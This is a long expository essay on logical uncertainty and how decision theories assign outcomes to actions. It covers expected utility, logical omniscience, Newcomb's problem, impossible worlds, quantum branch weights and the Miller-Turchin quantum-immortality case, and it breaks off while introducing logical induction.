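# Logical uncertainty and how decision theories assign outcomes to actions

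## What logical uncertainty is, and what it means to assign an outcome to an action

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person may know what pi is and how to compute it, yet have no idea whether some very distant digit is a 7. Mathematicians are in the same position with open conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis. They lack a piece of reasoning, and more facts about the physical world would not supply it. Philosophers and statisticians who study the subject ask how strongly one should believe such a claim before anyone has proved or refuted it, and how one should act in the meantime. People routinely act on unproved mathematics. Much of the encryption in daily use would fail if somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, and nobody has proved that this is impossible.

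Decision theory, the study of rational choice, provides a framework for acting under logical uncertainty. Any decision theory needs an outcome assignment, which is a rule for determining what would happen if the agent took a given action. In everyday cases, such as taking an umbrella to stay dry, every theory assigns the same outcome. They disagree when the outcome depends on something tied to the agent's own reasoning, such as another party's prediction of the choice or the output of a program that runs in many places.

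### Expected utility

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the standard account of choice, which divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the agent's options. Outcomes are the possible results, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about. States are the outside circumstances that determine which outcome each act leads to.

A hungry forager finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. She assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants or dreads it. She also assigns each state (each kind of mushroom it could be) a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly she believes that state is the true one. Her credences must add up to 1.

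| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, with each one weighted by the credence at the head of its column. If act $A$ leads to outcome $O_i$ in state $S_i$, then

$$EU(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i)\cdot U(O_i).$$

Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and not eating has an expected utility of −1. On this account, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, so the forager doesn't eat. "Expected" is a slightly misleading word here, since eating the mushroom yields a utility of either 1 or −100, never −19.2. The size of the bad outcome matters as much as its probability, so with these utilities the forager should eat only if her credence in the paddy straw exceeds 99/101,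 or about 98%.

The formula ranks acts in light of the agent's beliefs, so the act it ranks highest may not be the best one given all the facts. In an example from the same textbook, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts while water rises, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Someone with credence ½ that the miners are in each shaft would save five on average by blocking one shaft and nine by blocking neither. Blocking neither is therefore the rational act, even though anyone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft.

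If the missing fact is mathematical, the standard theory does not let us put the possible answers at the heads of the columns, write a credence beside each, and compute as before.

### Logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is hard to represent when credences attach to sets of possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the standard view is that people believe propositions, and that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, each a complete and logically consistent way things might be. Each world has a weight, the weights sum to 1, and one's credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds in its set. "This mushroom is a paddy straw" is true in some worlds and false in others, so one's credence in it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A truth of arithmetic holds in every world, so one's credence in it must be 1, and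 in its denial 0, even if no one has found the proof.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same result without mentioning worlds. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose B is true. Then every statement implies B, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone whose credences obey these laws must be as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial, and her credence in B must be 0. In neither case can she assign B a probability of 0.1, as nearly everybody would. Garrabrant and colleagues also think a good reasoner should assign about 0.1 to such a claim about a far-off digit, so long as she has no quick way of guessing the digit.

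The underlying idealisation, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is that the agent knows every logical consequence of what she believes. The agents in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry never forget anything, believe every logical truth to the highest degree, and can perform any action that is physically possible. The theory is about what such agents ought to do. Its defenders can fairly point out that it describes an ideal, but it gives little help to a person who must decide whether to bet and can't compute the digit.

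A well-known argument for the laws of probability seems to make the ideal a requirement. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together lose her money however things turn out. Suppose her credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, and she will bet at that price in either direction. If the digit is not a 7, a bookmaker who has computed it sells her, for 10 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if it is. The ticket pays nothing in any possible world. If the digit is a 7, he sells her the opposite ticket for 90 pence, and that ticket also pays nothing in any possible world. Her credence of 0.1 therefore exposes her to certain loss, just as an incoherent set of credences would. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, take this as a reason to doubt the test. The bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, and they think a standard that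 only an omniscient reasoner can meet is implausibly strong.

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms did much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised the difficulty against his own theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for "the cost of thinking", or whether doing so would lead to paradox.

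Hacking opened his reply of the same year, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, with Savage's remark, and argued that the problem is entirely general, covering logical consequence as well as logical truth. The agent must be certain of every theorem and, on learning an ordinary fact, must at once believe everything that follows from it. Hacking proposed weakening the requirement. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe this line of work, B must be at least as probable as A only once somebody has proved that A implies B. This permits a credence of 0.1 before the proof exists, but it does not explain why 0.1 is better than 0.6. Logical induction, which treats credences as prices in a market, is one of several later attempts to explain this.

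### Empirical, logical and indexical uncertainty

The forager's uncertainty is empirical because it concerns the physical world, and she could resolve it by examining the mushroom. Savage's bettor could resolve hers only by calculating.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold an entire game in his head. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, which is empirical uncertainty. But for any given game he knows which button presses produce which pictures on the screen, so he has no logical uncertainty. An ordinary player who had the complete source code but could not work out whether some sequence of presses wins would have a great deal of it. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. She is smaller than that world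 and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. On this account, any reasoner in Emmy's position will have some logical uncertainty, however diligent or well educated.

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is, or which copy one is, given how the world is. Suppose two exact copies of a person wake in identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2 on the outside of the doors, and both know this. Each can have a complete description of the building and do arithmetic flawlessly, and still not know her own room number. Demski and Garrabrant touch on problems of this kind when they ask how an agent should model a world from a point of view inside it.

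An agent can easily mistake logical uncertainty for empirical uncertainty, because both can lead to the same odds. Two gamblers might settle a bet with a logical coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, instead of tossing a physical one. If neither can compute the digit, both should presumably treat odd and even as equally likely, as they would heads and tails. But the digit is the same in every possible world, unlike the result of a coin toss.

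### Four answers to "what would happen if I did this?"

Even an agent with satisfactory credences can choose badly if it sets up its decision table wrongly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She labels her columns "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun in both, and decides not to study. Her mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying affects it. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. With the textbook's utilities (1 for a pass without fun, −8 for a failure without fun, 5 for a pass with fun, −2 for a failure with fun), the expected utility is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

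The repair is to weight each outcome by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(O_i \text{ given } A)\cdot U(O_i).$$

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* observes that almost everyone in the debate accepts something of this form. They disagree about what "given" means, and a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 illustrates the disagreement. A transparent box holds £1,000. A blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a demon with an excellent record predicted her choice, and put the million in the blue box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

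In evidential decision theory (EDT), "given" means "on learning that". The agent judges an act by what she should expect if she learned that she had done it. If she is 95% confident in the prediction, taking the blue box alone has an expected value of 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000, so she takes only the blue box.

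Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it would cause. She holds fixed everything the act cannot influence and works out what would follow from each act available to her. The demon either filled the box last night or left it empty, and her choice cannot change that. Whatever her credence that the million is there, she expects exactly £1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one, so she takes both.

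Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent judge an act by what would follow if her decision procedure gave that output everywhere it is run. On this view, the demon's prediction depends on the same procedure as her choice, so when she imagines a different output she must also imagine a different prediction, and she takes only the blue box. Her reasoning relies on a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would be true if a logical fact, such as a program's output, were different. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has a general method for evaluating these.

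Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy (a full list of what to do on each possible observation) that looked best before she observed anything. Suppose she is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who can read faces will rescue her only if she is going to pay him 1,000 dollars in town. Once in town, she has nothing to gain by paying, but she pays because the policy of paying is the one that gets her there.

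FDT and UDT overlap. Arbital's formula for FDT is a choice among policies, which makes FDT updateless too. FDT's distinctive idea is that choosing a procedure's output determines the result everywhere the procedure is run, while UDT's is that the agent does not choose a new policy after making observations.

FDT differs from EDT, though Newcomb's problem might suggest they are the same theory, and a case about smoking shows the difference. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the chance of cancer is 0.8 given that one smokes and 0.2 given that one doesn't, smoking is worth 1, and cancer is worth −10. An EDT agent calculates −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so it gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Defenders of EDT answer that a real smoker would notice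 the craving, which already carries all the evidence about the gene, so the act itself would add none. A CDT agent smokes without needing this defence. An FDT agent presumably smokes too, because the gene does not run anybody's decision procedure, and Arbital gives the corresponding verdict for a parallel case in which a parasite makes people fond of cats.

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreement. Those who favor taking one box point out that people who do so end up rich. Those who favor taking both argue that a friend who could see inside the blue box would advise taking both, whatever she saw there.

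### A hundred pumping stations

In a simpler case, without a demon, an operator must choose how to control 100 pumping stations. Plan L installs the same program at every station. The program works at all of them if C, an unproved claim of arithmetic, is true, and at none of them if C is false. The operator's credence in C is 0.9. Plan I gives each station its own parts, which work with probability 0.9, independently of the parts at other stations. The total value is the number of stations that work.

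Plan L has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Under Plan I, each station contributes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the expected value for all 100 stations is also 90. One shared fact determines the result of Plan L at every station, so either all of them run or all of them are dry. Plan I will almost certainly leave most stations running and some dry.

The four theories agree on these figures, because installing the program neither makes C true nor gives any evidence for it, and C, as described, is not about how the operator decides. A logically omniscient operator, however, would never arrive at 90 for Plan L, because she would know whether C was true and would value the plan at 100 or at 0. The real operator could look for a proof. If she could settle C before choosing, she would take Plan L when C was true and Plan I when it was false, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1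 × 90 = 99. Settling C is therefore worth up to 9 working stations to her, and if the search would lose her more than that, she should choose without it. This is the allowance for the cost of thinking that Savage wanted, but the operator can calculate it only if she is permitted a credence of 0.9 in C to begin with.

The full table for Plan I has 2¹⁰⁰ columns, one for each combination of working and failed stations, and every column describes a possible world. The table for Plan L has two columns, "C is true" and "C is false", and one of them describes no possible world, but the operator does not know which.

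## Why counting the worlds in which a plan works gives the wrong answer

The operator of the 100 pumping stations cannot assess Plan L by listing the ways things might be, counting those in which the program works, and dividing by the total. This method would spare her from forming a credence in C, and it usually works for dice and playing cards. How it fails for Plan L depends on whether she counts possible worlds, descriptions that nobody has refuted yet, or copies of the situation that actually exist.

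### Possible worlds

Like any claim of arithmetic, C holds in every possible world or in none, so the program works in either 100% or 0% of the worlds. The correct figure does not depend on how much the operator knows. It would be the same whether she were one line short of a proof or had never thought about C. She also cannot do the count without first finding out whether C is true, which is the question she was hoping to avoid.

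In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, the economist Lipman (1999) gives the example of a person who may take either 100 dollars or a box. She reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and holds 200 dollars otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, no consistent world contains an empty box, so the standard theory cannot distinguish the box from a sure 200 dollars and counts anyone who takes the 100 dollars as irrational. But if she has a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 1, the box looks like a gamble to her, and she might sensibly take the cash if she badly needs 100 dollars.

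Counting worlds gives the wrong answer even when the worlds differ. Plan I has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of working and failed stations, and any given station works in exactly half of them. Counting therefore gives each station a probability of ½ and the whole plan a value of 50, although each station is 90% reliable and the expected number of working stations is 90. Counting treats all the combinations as equally likely, which is right for the faces of a die but wrong here, because any one combination with 90 working stations is 9⁴⁰ times as probable as any one combination with 50.

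### Descriptions that nobody has refuted

One of the two columns in the operator's table for Plan L stands for an impossible world, a description that contains a contradiction she has not found. She might count every description she cannot yet refute, including the impossible ones.

Suppose an agent wants a credence that some distant digit of pi is a 7. If she counts two cases, "seven" and "not seven", she gets ½. If she counts each of the ten digits as a case, she gets 1/10. The second list only splits "not seven" into nine digits she already knew were possible, so it adds no information.

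The better answer is 1/10 because each numeral turns up about equally often in the digits of pi computed so far, not because of the number of lines in the list. The operator has no such knowledge about C to help her choose a natural list of cases. Suppose C says that every whole number has a certain property. If she lists two cases, "true" and "false", C gets probability 1/2 and Plan L is worth 50 stations. If she divides "false" into nine cases by the size of the smallest exception, C gets 1/10 and Plan L is worth 10. If she instead leaves "false" whole and divides "true" into 99 cases, 98 for different ranges of the length of the shortest proof and one for C being true but unprovable, C gets 99/100 and Plan L is worth 99. Plan I is worth 90 under all three lists, so she can make either plan worth more than the other without learning anything.

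These counts rely on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which says to give every case the same credence when no evidence favours any of them. Philosophers have known since the nineteenth century that this principle can give conflicting answers. Steeger and Read, in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, retell an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides between 4 and 5 centimetres long. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over the possible lengths will estimate a side of 4.5 centimetres. If she spreads it evenly over the possible areas of a face, which run from 16 to 25 square centimetres, she will estimate 20.5. No cube has both measurements, because a side of 4.5 gives a face of 20.25. Steeger and Read suggest finding out how the factory works. If a machine cuts one rod imprecisely and then copies it almost perfectly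 to build the frame, the length of that rod determines everything else, and she has a reason to spread her credence over lengths. She could not have found that reason from the list of cases alone, because it depends on how the machine works.

Dividing the worlds as finely as possible before counting them does not help the operator if the list still includes impossible worlds. For example, the ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" can be marked true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each sentence, including "the digit is 7", is true in half of these, so counting gives each one a probability of ½.

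Most of these descriptions are impossible because they give the digit more than one value, such as both 3 and 7. If she strikes those out, 11 remain, one for each digit and one in which all ten sentences are false, so the 7 gets 1/11. If she also strikes out the last of these, because the digit must have some value, the 7 gets 1/10. If she then computes the digit, one description remains and the 7 gets 1 or 0. The count at each stage depends on how much logic she has already applied, and counting gives her no reason to stop at ten descriptions rather than at eleven or one.

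### Giving weights to impossible worlds

The problem so far comes from weighting all worlds equally, and one can drop the equal weights while keeping the impossible worlds. The logician Hintikka (1975) defended such worlds in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*. Anyone who models belief with worlds must either assume logical omniscience or accept that some of the worlds the agent considers possible are logically inconsistent. Hintikka called these inconsistent worlds "impossible possible worlds".

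A "world" here may be just a single line in a table. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* records that Hintikka elsewhere called it "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" to describe small scenarios as worlds. The operator's two cases need to differ only on C and on how many stations run.

Lipman thinks it would be a mistake to add every impossible world to Savage's theory as an extra state and change nothing else, although this would be the simplest way to include them in a theory of choice. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every act, and an act is any way of assigning outcomes to states. If she can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2, and for all she knows each digit could be any numeral, Lipman estimates that she needs at least 100,000 states, only one of which is truly possible. She must then rank every way of assigning sums of money to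 those states, which is an odd requirement for an agent who was introduced because she can't do long calculations.

Some of the added states would also be very peculiar. Suppose the blackboard gives the box's contents as 200 × 1 dollars, and somebody who understands multiplication fails to see how much that is. To model her, we need a state in which multiplication works as usual and 200 × 1 is not 200. We can coherently describe a state in which it rains today, even if it doesn't, but this state is harder to make sense of. Savage's theory also requires the agent to have sensible preferences on the supposition that any given event has occurred. Lipman asks us to imagine three envelopes, where *a* holds 10 dollars more than *b*, *b* 10 more than *c*, and *c* 10 more than *a*. It is hard to say what a sensible preference among them would be.

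Lipman starts with the possible worlds and uses the agent's choices to work out which impossible ones to add. Suppose she holds ticket number 1,763 in a lottery with a prize of £100. If somebody tells her that the winning number is 1,763, she won't sell the ticket for £50. If somebody tells her instead that it is 41 × 43, she sells it, because she hasn't done the multiplication. The two messages are logically equivalent, so they leave the same possible worlds open, and no theory that uses only possible worlds can explain why she reacts differently. Lipman adds a world in which the winning number is 41 × 43 but is not 1,763. If she had reacted to both messages in the same way, he would have treated her as recognising the equivalence and added nothing.

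He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, such an agent can be described as maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds. She never has to rank strange new acts or say what she would do on learning something contradictory, because the impossible worlds are only used to describe her preferences. This elegantly answers two of Savage's worries, because it allows for ignorance of logic without asking how the agent decides how long to think, which can lead to a regress of decisions about decisions.

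As guidance for the operator, however, it leaves two gaps. The first is a source of weights. Lipman derives the weights from the agent's existing preferences, so an operator who has not made up her mind about C cannot get them this way. Even for an agent with settled preferences, the weights need not be her credences, because Lipman places no restriction on what an act pays in an added world. His proof gives the worlds equal weight and adjusts the payoffs to fit the preferences. Suppose someone values the box from the first example at 180 dollars. That could mean a weight of 0.1 on a world in which the box is empty, or a weight of 0.5 on a world in which it pays 160 dollars, since 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 160 = 180. The blackboard allows only 0 or 200, but the axioms do not rule out the second description. Lipman leaves restrictions on these payoffs to further work.

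A theory that allows contradictory worlds must also limit which contradictions it allows. In an earlier paper, *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman observed that theorists had proposed many logics with nonstandard worlds and that none was obviously the right one. His own method bases the choice on the agent, but it does not pick out a unique set of worlds for her, and it works only if her judgments of what is informative are transitive. If one message is at least as informative to her as a second, and the second is at least as informative as a third, then the first must be at least as informative as the third.

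This condition excludes anyone with a fixed amount of time to think. If the operator has to choose tomorrow, and needs a day to get from the axioms to a lemma and another day to get from the lemma to C, she can reach the lemma from the axioms in time, or C from the lemma, but not C from the axioms alone. Lipman acknowledges that his conditions rule out such a reasoner. This is a serious limitation here, because running out of time is the usual reason for having to act on an unproved claim.

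### Copies and quantum branches

We can also count things that really exist. If there were a thousand identical networks of pumping stations, we could count how many of them a plan succeeds in. The many-worlds (or Everett) interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that there are many such copies, because a quantum measurement with several possible results produces all of them, each in its own branch. Each branch has a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the branch's weight, or measure. The weights of the results add up to 1 and equal the probabilities that physicists ordinarily give those results.

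An outcome's share of the branches can be very different from its weight. Suppose a particle's spin will come out "up" with weight 0.9 and "down" with weight 0.1. On the simplest picture, measuring the spin directly produces one branch of each kind. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves 2003) describes another method, in which the experimenter first couples the particle to a second system and then reads the result off that system. Depending on the coupling, there might now be nine "up" branches and one "down", or one "up" and nine "down". The share of branches that are "up" is therefore ½, 9/10 or 1/10, depending on how the measurement is made, even though the total weight of "up" is 0.9 in all three cases.

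Greaves goes further and argues that the number of branches is not well defined. A branch is a part of the physical state that has, for practical purposes, stopped interfering with the others, and physics defines such parts only approximately. Drawing the boundaries slightly differently can greatly change the number of branches while hardly affecting the total weight of those with a given result. No physical fact determines how finely to divide the state, either. Many of the interactions that cause branching also involve position, which varies continuously, so there may be no definite number to find. A rule of caring equally about every branch is therefore not well defined. The lists of digits had the same problem, since the answer depended on how one divided the cases. Here weights solve it, because the weight of a result stays nearly the same however one divides the state.

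It is less clear what the weights mean. If every result occurs, they can't be the chances that one result occurs instead of another. Greaves holds that a person who believes in many worlds and knows how the experiment is set up should feel no uncertainty about the experiment beforehand. She will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down", and there is no further fact about which of them she will become. Greaves allows that after the split each successor may be uncertain which branch she is in until she looks at the dial, but this uncertainty is indexical.

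On Greaves's reading, the weight of a branch is how much one should care about the person in it. Suppose somebody who hates olives and loves chocolate has to decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will eat olives and her "down" successor will eat chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither will eat anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. With a weight of 0.7 on "down", signing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so she signs. This is the same sum as in the forager's table, but here 0.7 measures her concern for a successor who will certainly exist.

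Physicists and philosophers who accept many worlds do not all accept this. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that any rational agent must use these weights. Their proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind how an experimenter carries out a measurement, so long as the result leads to the same reward. The example with nine branches shows that someone who cares about the number of her successors will mind. Greaves finds only one compelling argument against caring about that number, which is that it is ill defined. Greaves accepts the weights as something close to a basic principle of rational concern, much as people accept that they should care about their own future. Steeger and Read describe rival derivations that appeal to uncertainty about one's location, and critics who think all such derivations are circular.

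Branch weights cannot replace a credence about pi, whichever side of the dispute is right. A distant digit of pi is the same in every branch, so the total weight of the branches in which it is a 7 is either 1 or 0. Greaves says that a person can be uncertain about something only if there is a fact about it that they don't know. The digit of pi meets this condition, but on her view the spin measurement does not.

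Suppose a person guesses the digit with a quantum device that gives each of the ten numerals a weight of 1/10. Her guess is then right in exactly 1/10 of the branches by weight, and she can know this without knowing the digit. Only the guess varies from branch to branch. If she instead decides in the ordinary way and writes down "7" before any branching that could have changed her mind, every later copy of her has written "7", and they are either all right or all wrong.

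### A guessed digit and seven coins

James Miller and Alexey Turchin's *Quantum Immortality* presents a case in which the two kinds of number are very easy to confuse. A man guesses the tenth digit of pi, which he doesn't know, and goes to sleep. While he sleeps, a device tosses seven coins whose results depend on quantum events. He survives if his guess is right or if all seven coins land heads, and otherwise he dies without waking. He believes in quantum immortality, the idea that he is sure to find himself alive because some branch always contains a survivor. What should he expect to have caused his survival?

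| | All seven heads (weight 1/128) | Any other result (weight 127/128) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess right (credence 1/10) | alive | alive |
| Guess wrong (credence 9/10) | alive | dead |

Both columns are branches that exist, and the numbers above them are their weights. Only one row describes a possible world, and the number beside each row is the credence that it is that one.

Treat survival for a moment as an ordinary piece of evidence. If the guess is right he survives in every branch, and if it is wrong he survives in 1/128 of them by weight. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, then gives

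$$Cr(\text{right given alive}) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times \tfrac{1}{128}} \approx 0.93.$$

So a man who wakes up should be about 93% confident that he guessed correctly. Miller and Turchin put this roughly as nine out of ten of his copies surviving because they guessed the digit. That can't be literally true of the branches in this story, because the surviving copies either all guessed right or all guessed wrong. The 93% is his credence that they all guessed right.

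The puzzle arises when he reasons before going to sleep. He is certain that he will survive, and he is 93% confident that his guess is right if he survives. It seems to follow that he should already be 93% confident of a digit he picked blindly, merely because he has arranged to die if he is wrong. Miller and Turchin call this conclusion nonsensical at first sight, but they treat accepting it as one of three possible responses. The second is to give up estimating such probabilities or to ignore quantum immortality. The third is that events that help a person survive in the future may somehow become apparent in advance. They think this idea deserves serious consideration because the other two responses are so unsatisfactory.

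None of the three seems necessary, because the argument uses two incompatible figures for survival. He got 93% by assuming that he would survive a wrong guess with probability 1/128, which makes his overall probability of surviving 0.1 + 0.9/128, or about 0.107. He then replaced 0.107 with 1 to carry the 93% back to the evening before. If he keeps 0.107, his credence in the guess that evening is 0.93 × 0.107, or about 0.1, which is what it was when he made the guess. If he is certain to survive, he is certain to survive a wrong guess too, so survival is no evidence about the digit and he should still be 10% confident in the morning. Miller and Turchin make this second argument themselves, adding that he will probably have guessed wrong, in which case the coins will have saved him.

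They see a drawback in this view. Because it follows the path by which each survivor came about, one's chance of being a given copy can depend on the order of copying. If a machine makes ten copies of a person at once, she has a 1/10 chance of being any one of them. If it makes each copy from the one before, she has only a 1/1,024 chance of being the last. This is a real difficulty for theories of personal identity, but it does not make the digit any easier to guess.

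The branch weights determine how much of the man's future contains seven heads, and how much contains a survivor under each assumption about the digit. But he can't work out from them how probable it is that the guess is right, or whether he should count his survival as something that might not have happened.

Greaves's reading helps to explain why the 93% is tempting. Suppose that he can bet on his guess before going to sleep, that only survivors pay or collect, and that he cares about each surviving branch in proportion to its original weight. A bet that wins £1 if the guess is right and loses £14 if it is wrong is worth 0.1 × 1 × £1 − 0.9 × 1/128 × £14, which is slightly above zero, so he should take it. He thinks the guess is probably wrong, but if it is, only 1/128 of the branches by weight will contain a survivor who has to pay. He therefore bets as if he were 93% confident, although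 his credence is still 10%. If instead he cares fully about whichever successors survive, however little weight they have, his credence is still 10% but the same bet is worth 0.1 × £1 − 0.9 × £14 = −£12.50, and he should refuse it.

Miller and Turchin meant the case as a model for someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everybody. She might survive because she is wrong about the danger, which they assume is the same in every branch, or because humanity is extremely lucky in a few branches. In the published version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that combining her view with quantum immortality means rejecting simple Bayesian reasoning or going beyond it. The calculations above point to a more modest conclusion, that quantum immortality makes it hard to state how probable her survival was if she is right about the danger. Once she has stated that probability, Bayes' rule works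 in either direction.

### Checking a set of weights

Before relying on a set of weights, the operator can test them by redescribing a case. If she divides a case $E$ into $E_1, \dots, E_k$, which exclude one another and between them cover all of $E$, then the weights should satisfy

$$w(E) = w(E_1) + \dots + w(E_k).$$

Her credence that C is false is 0.1. She can split that case into nine, by the size of the smallest exception, and divide the 0.1 among them however her evidence suggests. Her credence in C stays at 0.9, so Plan L is still worth 90 stations. If the split changes the plan's value, she has been counting cases without weighting them by their probability.

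The test applies only when a person can recognise that two descriptions refer to the same thing. The woman who sold her lottery ticket gave different weights to "1,763" and "41 × 43", but she has not broken the rule because she has not yet done the multiplication. Passing the test also doesn't prove that her judgment is good. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 in C both pass, and she needs evidence about C to choose between them.

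The conjecture C has the same truth value in every branch, so the share of branches in which it holds is 1 or 0. If a plan succeeds in 90% of branches by weight, its success must depend on something that varies between them, such as a valve or a coin, and an agent must not use that 0.9 as her probability for C. But if nine in ten conjectures resembling C have turned out to be true, she can treat that as evidence about C, because those conjectures are separate claims with separate answers, and C could turn out like the true ones or like the false ones.

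## Forming a credence in a claim one cannot yet prove

If nine in ten conjectures resembling C have turned out to be true, 0.9 is a natural starting credence for the operator. She still needs to know what standard that credence must meet, and whether to act on it or keep looking for a proof.

### A standard that no program can meet

The usual standard is coherence. A coherent reasoner gives every provable sentence a credence of 1 and every refutable sentence a credence of 0. If two sentences can't both be true, her credence that one of them is true is the sum of her credences in each. The Dutch-book argument supports this standard, but it allows the bookmaker to profit from any logical fact that the agent has not worked out, as in the example of the ticket on the digit of pi. The operator can't meet this standard, and neither can any program that has to cover all the sentences of ordinary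 arithmetic, however powerful the computer.

Suppose a program takes any sentence of arithmetic and, in a finite time, prints a coherent credence in it. We can then write a second program, Q, that runs the first on the sentence "Q prints 0". If the credence is above ½, Q prints 1, so anyone can refute the sentence by following Q's steps, and its credence should have been 0. Otherwise Q prints 0, so anyone can prove the sentence the same way, and its credence should have been 1. The first program's credence is incoherent in both cases.

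### Coherence over a few sentences

Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, relaxed the standard by requiring the agent's credences to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences that bear on her problem. Suppose the operator is thinking about C and a lemma M, and has noticed that M implies C. Of the four ways to mark the two sentences true or false, she can rule out the one in which M is true and C is false. She might give the others probabilities of 0.7 (both true), 0.2 (only C true) and 0.1 (neither true). Her credence is then 0.9 in C and 0.7 in M, and a bookmaker who knows only the logic that she knows can't devise bets on these two sentences that are certain to lose her money. If C is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2 also implies it, but she hasn't noticed that implication, so her credences need not respect it.

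The set can change as she thinks. If she discovers that C implies another claim to which she had given a credence of 0.4, she has to lower her credence in C, raise her credence in the other claim, or do both. Gaifman emphasises that subjective probabilities shift with context in this way. His repair makes 0.9 a permissible credence in C, but it makes 0.6 equally permissible, so she needs some other way to arrive at the number.

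### Random theories

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) assigns credences to sentences of arithmetic by building theories at random. The process draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely than long ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts the axioms or a sentence already kept. If it runs forever, it settles every sentence as true or false, and the prior credence in a sentence is the probability that it is settled as true. Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has positive probability, even if it has infinitely many axioms. Tossing a separate fair coin for each axiom would give a theory with infinitely many axioms probability zero.

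A program can only approximate this prior, because it has no general way to tell whether a new sentence contradicts the old ones. It has to keep the sentence provisionally, go on searching for a contradiction, and revise its credences if it finds one. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note that Demski's method gives credences that become coherent in the limit, but that limiting coherence guarantees little. A reasoner could be certain that a program will output 0, and equally certain that it will output 1, until she can run it, and still be coherent in the limit. The limit is 1 if C is provable and 0 if it is refutable, as an omniscient operator would have said at the start, but the real operator needs a sensible credence in the meantime.

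Placing more conditions on a reasoner's limiting credences doesn't help her. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that some priors satisfy a long list of attractive conditions. One of these, proposed by Gaifman in 1964, is that confidence in a claim about every number should approach certainty as one sees more and more of its instances. Sawin and Demski then showed that no program can even approximate credences that meet this condition, satisfy a weak form of coherence, and are never certain without proof.

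### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues instead ask for credences that improve before proofs are found. Their method, logical induction, treats a credence as a price. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents for C represents a credence of 0.9. The reasoner publishes prices each day and must buy or sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the proofs in order. By day *n* it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

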